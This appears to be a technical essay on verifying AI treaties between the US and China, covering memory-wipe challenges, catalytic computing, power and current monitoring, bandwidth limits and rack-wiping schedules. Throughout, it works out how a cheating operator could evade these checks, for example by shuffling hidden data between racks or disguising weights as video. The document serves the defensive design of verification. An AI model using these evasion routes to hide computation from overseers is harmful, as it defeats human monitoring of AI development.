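The best-developed protocol checks that a machine is doing nothing. In the simplest model, the verifier fills 99 per cent of the memory with random bits, as Perito and Tsudik did with sensors, but waits until the end of the period to ask for them back. To pass, the prover must keep the bits the whole time, which leaves only about 1 per cent of the memory for other data.

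Another version sends far less data and also keeps the processor busy:

1. The verifier sends a 100-bit seed, and the prover uses a deliberately slow function to expand it into a fill.
2. The verifier sends a new 100-bit number, which the prover expands with a fast hash into a second string as long as the fill.
3. The prover multiplies the two strings bit by bit, adds up the products, and replies whether the total is odd or even.
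4. The verifier reports the prover if the answer is wrong or takes more than twice the honest time. Otherwise it sends another number.

Each reply is a single bit, so a prover that has lost part of the fill can guess correctly half the time. It would pass seven rounds less than 1 per cent of the time.

If the host has spare memory, the deadline allows more space for other work than the 1.4 GB that the fill leaves free. An H200 needs at least 29 milliseconds to read its memory, and twice that is long enough to bring in 3.7 GB over PCIe 5. The author also worries that the CPU could do part of the calculation, and suggests using matrix multiplication instead because GPUs are much better at it.

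An operator serving a model can't spend all its time answering these questions. For this case, the author sketches a protocol in which the verifier scrambles the memory block by block with a secret, reversible function. The prover can't tell useful data from noise, so it doesn't know what it could discard. It runs the declared job through a program that unscrambles the data, performs one step and scrambles the result. At the end, it returns the memory for checking.

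The program has to contain the secret without revealing it, which requires *program obfuscation*. The author would like to assume a perfect form of obfuscation that is impossible in general, and hopes that a weaker form will suffice, but even the weaker form would slow the computation enormously. The unused memory starts as zeros, so if the same function scrambles every block, the unused blocks will all look identical and the prover can store just one copy. Mixing a different random value into each block would prevent this, and the author suspects that the scheme needs something like it. A version designed only for the matrix multiplications and simple functions in neural networks might be more practical.

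### Computing in borrowed memory

Even a perfect protocol of this kind would not rule out all other work, because memory full of noise can still help with a calculation. A program can change the noise reversibly, use the changed values, and then restore the original. This is called *catalytic computation*, after the chemical catalysts that assist a reaction without being used up. *Streaming with Catalytic Memory* (2026) credits the idea to Buhrman, Cleve, Koucký, Loff and Speelman, who asked in 2014 what a computer could do with a full hard drive.

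Suppose two memory cells, A and B, hold the fill values 89 and 61, and the machine has one free cell for a running total. Its task is to multiply 5 by 7. As in the toy fill, it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Step | A | B | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 89 | 61 | 0 |
| Add A × B to the total | 89 | 61 | 94 |
| Add 5 to A, then subtract A × B from the total | 94 | 61 | 83 |
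| Add 7 to B, then add A × B to the total | 94 | 68 | 73 |
| Subtract 5 from A, then subtract A × B from the total | 89 | 68 | 35 |
| Subtract 7 from B | 89 | 61 | 35 |

The total is 5 × 7, and both cells hold their original values again. The method works for any fill because the noise cancels. The numbers 5 and 7 could also be the results of longer calculations that the machine adds to the borrowed cells and later subtracts. *Frontier Space-Time Algorithms Using Only Full Memory* (2026) builds its algorithms from routines like this.

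Full memory can still add considerable computing power in theory. *Collapsing Catalytic Classes* (2025) describes machines whose free memory grows only with the logarithm of the input size. Adding a large full memory helps these machines at least as much as letting them make random choices or lucky guesses. It also lets them calculate determinants, which researchers think neither of those aids would allow. According to *Understanding Robust Catalytic Computing* (2026), they can also raise matrices to powers. Full memory still seems much less useful than empty memory. *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026) cites a proof that a computer making random choices could solve, reasonably quickly, every problem that these machines can solve with full memory. Most theorists believe that the same amount of empty memory would let them solve far harder problems.

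A memory test alone can't prove that a machine did nothing else. The memory exhaustion note allows for this by treating as harmless any computation the prover could do with 1 per cent of its memory free and the other 99 per cent borrowed. Its author suggests thinking of these computations as those that fit in the free 1 per cent, because the borrowed memory is probably not much use.

For AI models that is probably right. In the theory, the machine has a separate, read-only copy of its input that doesn't count toward its memory, but a hidden model's weights have to be stored somewhere. Borrowed memory can't store them, because it would have to hold both the weights and the noise. It can only provide workspace, and timed challenges make that difficult too. If the verifier asks for cell A while the cell holds 94, the prover has to subtract 5 before answering. In a long calculation, the prover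 might have to reverse thousands of steps before the deadline.

### How much fits in the remaining space

An H100's caches and registers together hold about 120 MB. A server might also have 1 GiB of residual memory. The table shows the largest model that would fit in each space, assuming one byte per parameter to run it and 16 bytes to train it. The real limits are lower, because a model also needs room for its intermediate results.

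| Space | Size | Largest model it could run | Largest model it could train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caches and registers of one H100 | 120 MB | 120 million parameters | 7 million |
| Residual memory of one server | 1 GiB | 1.1 billion | 67 million |
| The unfilled 1% of an H200's HBM | 1.4 GB | 1.4 billion | 88 million |
| All of an H200's HBM | 141 GB | 141 billion | 8.8 billion |

Even at one byte per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 70 GB, about 65 times the residual memory. These limits apply to an isolated server. If servers stay connected, the verifier has to add up the residual memory of the whole group.

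The prover could run a larger model if the weights arrived from other storage as the GPU needed them, but this would usually be slow. A job takes roughly as long as the slower of its two parts:

running time ≈ max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

A typical model has to read all its weights once to generate one token for one user. The table shows how long this takes for 70 GB of weights. The last column shows how many tokens the GPU would have to process with each load of the weights before computing, rather than the link, became the bottleneck. These counts are based on an assumed 1,000 trillion operations per second and two operations per weight for each token.

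| Where the weights come from | Time per token for one user | Slowdown | Tokens per load to keep the GPU busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPU's own HBM | 15 milliseconds | none | 100 |
| Other GPUs, by NVLink | 0.16 seconds | 11 times | 1,100 |
| Host DRAM, by PCIe 5 | 1.1 seconds | 75 times | 7,800 |
| A 400-gigabit network link | 1.4 seconds | 96 times | 10,000 |
| A fast disk | 7 seconds | 480 times | 50,000 |

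A hidden chatbot with one user would be almost useless over PCIe, but work that uses each loaded value many times slows down much less. Examples include reading a long prompt, where the model processes all the tokens together, and training on large batches. Even a small workspace allows this reuse: when multiplying large matrices, 1 GiB is enough for about 16,000 operations per value loaded, which could keep the GPU about half busy over PCIe.

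Full HBM hampers serving a model more than training one, which is the opposite of what an agreement that permits serving and forbids training needs. The verifier can fix this by filling or removing all other storage from which the prover could load the data.

### Counting chip-hours and power

Small jobs need a different check, which Baker and colleagues call *compute accounting*. The verifier estimates from outside the chips how much computing they did in total, then checks that the declared work accounts for nearly all of it. As with replay, the verifier also has to confirm that the declared work happened.

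The simplest unit is the chip-hour, which an electricity meter on each server can help count. The verifier converts the declared number of operations into chip-hours by dividing it by the number a chip should perform in an hour. That rate is hard to know because AI chips run at between less than 1 per cent and around 90 per cent of their theoretical peak, depending on the work and the software. About 50 per cent is common in training.

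Suppose the operator's 1,000 GPUs run for a day, or 24,000 chip-hours, and the verifier assumes they trained a model at 50 per cent of peak. An honest operator that managed only 40 per cent would have 4,800 chip-hours it couldn't explain. One that reached 60 per cent could finish the declared work early and have 4,000 chip-hours left for other work. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a rate that operators can achieve in practice and helping slower ones reach it. The prover might also exaggerate the declared work, for example by including calculations it never ran, so the verifier has to check the code for unnecessary operations.

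Power readings could give a more direct estimate, since every operation uses energy, but the energy per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* measured from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules per operation on an A100, depending mostly on the number format. Even in 16-bit arithmetic, changing the data being multiplied roughly doubled the energy. A prover can therefore do the declared work with little energy, let the verifier assume it took more, and use the difference for hidden work.

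The paper expresses the hidden work that a power reading can't exclude as a fraction of the GPU's full capacity in the declared format. If the declared work uses a fraction *h* of that capacity, the limit is the smaller of

*h* × (*r*_high − *r*_low) / *r*_hidden + *b* and (1 − *h*) × γ

Here *r*_high and *r*_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, *r*_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and *b* allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The second expression is the time left over multiplied by γ, the speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one. For 16-bit declared work and 8-bit hidden work, *r*_high, *r*_low and *r*_hidden are 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules, *b* = 0.26 and γ = 2. The worst case is at *h* = 0.42, where both expressions equal 1.16. The GPU could then do more hidden operations than it could do in the declared format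 over the whole period.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it can't exclude |
|---|---|
| Power and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Also that hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two tested AI workloads | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was warm and had data loaded throughout | 0.059 |

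The 1.16 figure may be pessimistic, because it assumes that everything favours the cheat at once. In an actual test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the GPU's capacity without using more energy than an honest run could have. The lower figures need information that verifiers don't yet have. In particular, verifiers have no deployable way to confirm the clock speed, and without that confirmation, rerunning the declared work leaves the limit at about 1. All the measurements come from A100s, and the paper gives no limit for a whole data centre.

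Power measurements are more informative when the GPU should be idle. With *h* = 0, only *b* remains, so the limit is 0.26. Much of that allowance is for multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. If we instead assume the energy use of the two tested AI workloads, the limit falls to about 0.05. Combined with a memory fill, this would be fairly strong evidence against a hidden job, because the job would have to be both small and slow.

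### Recognising the declared work

Another approach, which Baker and colleagues also discuss, is to compare a chip's pattern of power use with the pattern the declared work should produce. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 by clamping a current probe around its auxiliary power supply. Kimpson trained a program on recordings of permitted work, in which the GPU idled or served a language model, and the program then flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds.

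It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 1,000 GPUs would produce about 114 false alarms an hour, but this estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single alarm and the GPU was busy for only half an hour of that time.

The monitor's weak point is its recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one of the hidden training runs. It raised no more alarms on permitted work than before, so there was no sign of the failure. The verifier therefore has to watch the operator make the recordings and later test the monitor with training the verifier has arranged itself. The verifier would also have to record the memory challenges, since they are work too.

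The test model had 168 million parameters, which would need about 2.7 GB to train at 16 bytes per parameter. A job that had to fit into 1 GiB would be smaller, and its pattern might differ. Evidence for larger installations comes from simulation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a meter for a whole facility, but its simulated workload is the size of a single accelerator board.

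All such measurements have significant error bars, so Baker and colleagues think the measurements suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. That share will become more dangerous if AI systems continue to need less computing for the same abilities.

### The case for jointly run servers

The memory exhaustion note expresses doubt that this problem is worth solving and favors the plan in which American and Chinese technicians set up the servers together in Greenland. Both sides would see what they were installing, so they wouldn't have to infer it from memory contents or power use. If the two countries want no computing at all, they can switch the GPUs off, and inspectors can check the building's power and cooling. The note recommends that, before designing more protocols, researchers list the properties a treaty might need to verify, so that others can judge whether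 something simpler would work.

Joint installation is a strong alternative when anyone can download the model's weights, as with Llama 3.3 70B, the note's example. It is less attractive to a company with a secret model, because the foreign technician might copy the model. Someone would also have to guard the servers afterwards, and the chips might contain hidden functions that neither technician could see.

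In the small trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues propose for checking samples of declared work, the verifier supplies and operates the machines, while the prover controls what leaves the building and watches the operators. This protects the prover's secrets better than letting a foreign technician handle the weights. But a state might accept this arrangement for a few racks and refuse to give a rival that much control over all its data centres.

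Software checks let the operator keep its hardware at home. They also let it run secret models and change them without calling in a foreign technician, which is the best argument for them. But they are more of a burden than they sound, because a verifier that relies on full memory also needs guards, sensors and control of the cables. Once those are in place, the two sides have paid for much of what a joint server would require.

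The two approaches can also work together. Before the technicians install the agreed model, they could wipe the server's memory to remove anything its previous owner left there. Nothing else needs to run at that point, and both sides can see that the cables are disconnected.

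## Running the checks across a data centre

Suppose a verifier wipes rack A in the morning and rack B in the afternoon. The prover can keep its hidden data on B until A has passed, then copy it to A before B's turn. Both racks pass every challenge and the data survives. The same trick works with a hundred racks, because the prover only has to move the data off each rack before the verifier wipes it.

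Unplugging each rack during its own wipe doesn't solve this, because B can send A everything A lost once A is back online. The verifier can fill all the connected machines and make them hold the fill until the last one has answered. Or it can wipe them in groups, and connect wiped groups to unwiped ones only by links too slow to carry much. A link limited to 10 MB per second would carry 26 GB during a 43-minute wipe.

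Filling every GPU's memory at once stops the whole data centre, but checking it then takes little computation. If 100,000 H200s are all full at once, a terabyte of hidden data has to displace 0.007 per cent of their combined HBM, wherever the prover puts it. About 65,000 random challenges, fewer than one per GPU, give a 99 per cent chance of hitting it. At the hashing speed measured on Amodo's test processor, one 32-thread server could work out the expected answers in half an hour. Catching 3 GB of hidden data with the same probability would take about 22 million challenges, which would occupy that server for a week.

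Every other device that stores data has to be either full during the wipe or on the far side of a slow link. samdorey lists switches on three networks that need attention. The frontend network carries prompts, answers and files, the backend network carries traffic between GPUs in different racks, and the management network lets the operator control the machines. If the verifier can't fill a switch's memory, it can put the slow link between the switch and the rack, so that any data stored on the switch returns slowly.

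The same applies to shared disks. If fifty racks can reach a storage server, the server and all fifty racks have to be full at the same time, which could keep the racks idle for a day or more. Putting the server behind the slow link is simpler, provided the racks have no disks of their own.

### Running time lost to wipes

The share of time a machine loses to wipes is the length of a wipe divided by the time from the start of one wipe to the start of the next. A 43-minute wipe once a day takes up 3 per cent of a machine's time, which across 100,000 GPUs is equivalent to leaving 3,000 switched off.

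| Working time between wipes | 2-minute wipe | 43-minute wipe | 2.8-hour wipe | 24-hour wipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 17% | 81% | 94% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 3% | 42% | 74% | 96% |
| 6 hours | 0.6% | 11% | 32% | 80% |
| 24 hours | 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 week | 0.02% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 12.5% |

The 43-minute and 24-hour columns are samdorey's estimates for a GB200 system without and with its disks. The other two columns are times for streaming random data to a rack. Sending 500 TB over one 400-gigabit link takes 2.8 hours. If each of the rack's 72 GPUs had its own link of that speed, the links would together carry nearly 4 TB per second and deliver the 500 TB in about two minutes.

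The disks couldn't absorb 4 TB per second. That would take 400 drives each sustaining 10 GB per second, but samdorey's test drive averaged 160 MiB per second. Without disks, the rack holds at most about 38 TB and would fill up in about ten seconds.

At that speed the reload would probably take longer than the wipe, because the operator has to restart the operating system, load the drivers and copy in the model. One rack can receive a 1 TB model over a 400-gigabit link in 20 seconds. But if a 100,000-GPU site wipes all 1,400 racks at once, they all need the same file at the same time. If the storage bank has ten such links and sends each rack its own copy, the last rack waits 46 minutes. Broadcasting one copy to every rack would avoid the queue.

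The reload also needs a fast channel that is exempt from any bandwidth limit, which makes it the obvious place to smuggle data in. The verifier's equipment on that channel should check each block's hash against a list of approved files and stop any block that isn't on it. The list has to include the operating system and the model-serving software as well as the weights.

Wiping memory deletes the cached values of conversations in progress. But the text of a 6,000-token conversation is only about 24 KB, so the rack can fetch it again over a slow link and recompute the 1.2 GB of cache. An approved training run is harder to resume because its weights change at every step and so cannot be listed in advance. Frequent wipes therefore suit sites that have promised only to serve models.

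### Partial and random wipes

An operator could reduce the downtime by wiping each system one part at a time. This can work only if each part stays full until the last one has been filled. Otherwise it fails for the same reason that wiping rack A before rack B does. For example, an operator could stop accepting new conversations on an H200, fill the memory that each existing conversation frees when it ends, and overwrite the weights last. The GPU would keep earning money for most of the fill.

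If the approved weights stay in place and count as part of the fill, the verifier can challenge them too, but the prover may be able to free memory by compressing them, because weights are not perfectly random. Compressing 60 GB of weights by 10 per cent would give the prover 6 GB to hide things in.

Another option is to wipe racks at random times. This stops the prover from planning its work around the schedule, but it leaves some racks unwiped for long periods. If each rack has a constant chance of a wipe, averaging one a day, 5 per cent of the racks at any moment will have gone more than three days without one. A hidden job that needs 28 uninterrupted hours would never finish under a fixed daily schedule, but it would have a 31 per cent chance of finishing under the random one. A better rule would be to wipe each rack at unpredictable times that are never more than a day apart.

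### Limiting what can enter

After a wipe, a rack holds only the approved reload and whatever survived in residual memory. Anything else it holds later must have come in over a cable or been computed there since. Limiting the rate at which cables can carry data therefore makes the wipes more effective, and the wipes stop the prover from getting around that limit by slowly accumulating data.

The combination matters most for hidden training. Racks that train one model together have to keep exchanging huge amounts of data to update its weights. Racks that serve a text model mostly exchange text with users.

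The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, uses this difference. It recommends a "Plan A" in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The plan's verification proposals include removing the backend network, tapping the frontend network and wiping memory periodically.

In detailed notes on the plan, a critic objected that removing the backend network alone would not slow training much, because the frontend network might carry 1 TB per second per rack. The critic proposed a limit of 10 MB per second, estimating that a rack serving text needs only a few MB per second. At that limit, sending an update to a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours at one byte per parameter.

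Clymer (2026), in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, suggests 100 KB per second, a hundred times less. He starts from Google's 480 trillion tokens a month and roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, which gives about 6,200 tokens, or 20 KB, per second for a rack of 100. But this average includes chips that were doing other work. The H200 in the earlier example generates about 2,100 tokens per second when busy, so a rack of 72 would send out about 600 KB per second. Clymer's limit would throttle such a rack, so a limit nearer the critic's figure looks more realistic.

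The table shows how long different hidden uploads would take. To stop one completely, the verifier has to wipe the rack before the upload finishes.

| What the prover uploads | Size | Time at 10 MB per second | Time at 100 KB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion-parameter update, one byte each | 1 TB | 28 hours | 116 days |
| The same update, heavily compressed | 27 GB | 46 minutes | 3 days |
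| One small "expert" model | 3 GB | 5 minutes | 8 hours |
| One tiny expert | 5 MB | half a second | 50 seconds |

A daily wipe stops the first upload under either limit, but stops the compressed one only under the stricter limit. Tightening the limit a hundredfold has the same effect on these uploads as wiping a hundred times as often, and it causes no downtime unless it slows legitimate work.

The compressed update is a realistic threat. Covenant-72B, a language model, was trained with a method designed for slow connections, which compressed updates 146-fold and sent them once every 30 training steps. The critic applied those figures to a trillion-parameter model. Each five minutes of computing would require nearly 50 minutes of sending at 10 MB per second, so training would run about ten times slower, well short of the thousandfold slowdown the critic was looking for. The estimate is rough,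 because Covenant-72B's training used only 20 copies of the model and a leading data centre would need thousands.

Wipes add a further obstacle because a wiped rack goes back to the approved version of the model and has to receive all the accumulated updates again. Each small update is easy to compress, but together they change nearly every weight. A rack wiped daily never catches up if these changes take up 1 TB, but if the prover can compress them a hundredfold, it catches up in 17 minutes and loses about 1 per cent of the day. The value of a daily wipe therefore depends heavily on how well the accumulated changes compress, which is probably easy for light retraining of an approved model and much harder for a long training run.

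### Training in one place and practising in another

Clymer describes a form of hidden training that needs less communication. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores. Making the attempts is much like ordinary serving. A state could produce attempts on the 95 per cent of its chips under inspection, and use the other 5 per cent, in secret data centres, to train on the best of them.

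The prover would have to get the attempts out and new versions of the model in. Clymer suggests the prover could hide the attempts among the roughly 1 per cent of outputs that current replay prototypes can't reproduce exactly. To get new versions in, the prover could split a 100 GB model into 32 independent experts of about 3 GB, each on its own rack. Under Clymer's limit of 100 KB per second, an expert would take eight hours to upload, leaving the rack 16 hours to use it before the next daily wipe.

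He therefore wants wipes every few minutes, which would force the prover to use experts of around 5 MB. Nobody he knows of has split a near-frontier model into 20,000 pieces that small and kept it working well. A 43-minute wipe can't run every few minutes. Ten-second streaming might, but only if the reload and restart were almost instant. It would then take up about 3 per cent of the time, with five minutes of work between wipes.

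Memory that a wipe misses is another problem. Clymer calculates that a 1 GB model takes up 0.005 per cent of the memory in a 100-GPU rack, so a wipe has to cover more than 99.99 per cent of the rack's memory. samdorey hopes to keep unwiped memory below 1 GiB. If that limit applies to each server, a rack with 18 compute trays could keep 19 GB through every wipe, enough for six of the 3 GB experts, which the prover would not have to upload again.

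For these reasons Clymer lists frequent wipes as "maybe impractical". He thinks this kind of training would be impractical with current algorithms if declared work were shown to account for more than 95 per cent of a site's computing or memory, or if the unexplained part of the site's output were cut below 0.01 per cent. After further discussion he added that these two measures were probably workable at short notice, but he did not say this of wipes.

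The amount of secret computing matters too. Clymer's example assumes that 5 per cent of computing is secret, and he notes that intelligence agencies have historically counted hidden weapons to within about 15 per cent. AI Futures Project's most optimistic figure is 0.1 per cent, which would leave a cheat with one-fiftieth as much hardware for the training half of the scheme.

Video could undermine the bandwidth limit. Someone who worked on Plan A's verification proposals replied to the critic that agents which operate computers or robots may need to receive a lot of it. If a rack may take in 100 MB per second, a terabyte of weights disguised as video can arrive in under three hours. A verifier could set separate limits for incoming and outgoing data, but these agents would need a high limit on incoming data, which a cheater could use to bring in the weights.

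Clymer also doubts that limits on communication would hold for long against better algorithms, especially if AI systems designed those algorithms. He guesses that working around one of his stronger measures would take at least a year without AI help. A developer might also skip large training runs and learn from many small ones, sending out only the results. He imagines each rack of 100 GPUs training a model the size of GPT-3 every few hours. That seems much too fast. Shavit's figures imply that such a run would take about five weeks on 100 H100s, so a daily wipe would interrupt it. But a rack could complete a run with a thirty-sixth of GPT-3's computation between daily wipes, so the wipes would do little to stop research at that scale.

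### Why memory matters if the outputs are checked

The critic's strongest question about Plan A was why a rack's memory contents matter if the verifier checks every bit that leaves the rack. If replay shows that each output came from an approved model and a declared input, a secret model in the same rack can't have influenced the outputs, so its results never leave the rack.

The reply was that wipes are a second line of defence, since spare computing power might be doing undeclared work and sending out the results through a channel the taps miss or through small errors in the replay. The person replying also asked how far anyone can reduce such leaks. Cankaya considers it much more achievable to limit physical side channels, such as radio signals and power-line fluctuations, to below kilobits per second than to eliminate them.

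At one kilobit per second, sending out even the 27 GB compressed update would take seven years. Such a leak is too slow to synchronise racks, but it could carry the result of an experiment in seconds. The reply is therefore convincing for research on small models and less so for one large training run.

Neither side mentioned that wipes also limit what a state could gain by suddenly leaving the agreement. A state could train a secret model inside a monitored site for six months, send nothing out, and then leave the agreement and remove the taps. Even perfect checks on outputs would not have prevented this. A complete wipe every night would leave the state with at most one day's progress. This seems a better argument for wipes than the fear of leaks, at least where the worry is a sudden breakout.

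The critic thought combining wipes with bandwidth limits could be very powerful, because it would force a cheat to keep each rack's contents close to the approved model. The prover would also not have to reveal any secrets. The critic objected on practical grounds because, on their reading, Amodo had found that wiping a rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 TB untouched.

The respondent was surprised by the 24-hour figure and said the plan had assumed that solid-state disks would sit outside the racks, though this might not have been in the published version. Approved weights would be reloaded quickly from a separate bank. Without disks in the racks, the relevant figure would be 43 minutes.

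That answer is right about the disks, but both times were extrapolated from smaller machines, not measured on a rack. The 100 TB is also hard to reconcile with samdorey's target of less than 1 GiB. The 43 minutes excludes the reload and the restart, so the real interruption would be longer.

The reply offered two faster methods. In one, the backend cables would run to a few "memory verifier" servers controlled by the verifier. These servers would pick racks at random, send them noise and check that it came back intact. This would also stop the racks from exchanging data over those cables. Each server would need enough hardware to produce up to 4 TB of noise a second.

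The other is to cut the power. Ordinary memory loses its contents within seconds or minutes, or more slowly if someone has chilled it. A ten-minute power cut every day would take up 0.7 per cent of running time, and the verifier could confirm it by watching the machines being unplugged. Cutting the power would not erase a hidden battery-backed module or a flash chip on a network card. A fill might miss those too, so inspectors have to look for them under either method.

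### Probes and the hours between checks

The device that sends the challenges and times the replies has to belong to the verifier, and the prover will worry that it is being used to spy. Wipes raise less concern than checks on live data, since the replies contain only noise. The prover can also write its own program to fill the memory, because the verifier judges only the answers and the timing and doesn't have to install any code on the prover's machines.

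Cankaya wants each probe to have its own reporting channel and a source of random numbers the prover can't predict. His wider design sends challenges in through a one-way optical link, and the prover watches a copy of the signal to confirm that nothing travels back. He leaves open where the verifier's own equipment should sit, but it might be inside the prover's site, with a secured line to the outside. For the network taps, he suggests regularly signing a running summary of the records, so that the prover can't drop any in transit unnoticed. Records of failed memory challenges would need the same protection.

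Between wipes, the verifier depends on guards and sensors. A technician who carries in a single 15 TB disk and plugs it into a rack delivers as much data as a 10 MB per second link would in 17 days. Cankaya's plan therefore calls for watching the people who enter and continuously monitoring the taps' cabling. Sensors installed by the verifier detect suspicious radio and acoustic signals, and send nothing out unless they raise an alarm.

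The pilots running in the second half of 2026 mostly test other parts of the system. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with replay on a rack of H200s, and lists memory wipes as a separate line of work. It also describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods on racks of H100s. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. A wipe protocol will need the same kind of testing.

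According to *Fides*, an open-source project from August 2026, Amodo graded memory wipes "uncertain" in its own review of the 17 engineering tasks behind Plan A. Fides includes a wipe with random spot checks, but the wipe runs entirely in software on simulated memory. Nobody appears to have published a test in which a whole rack of AI servers filled its memory, answered the challenges and resumed its normal workload.
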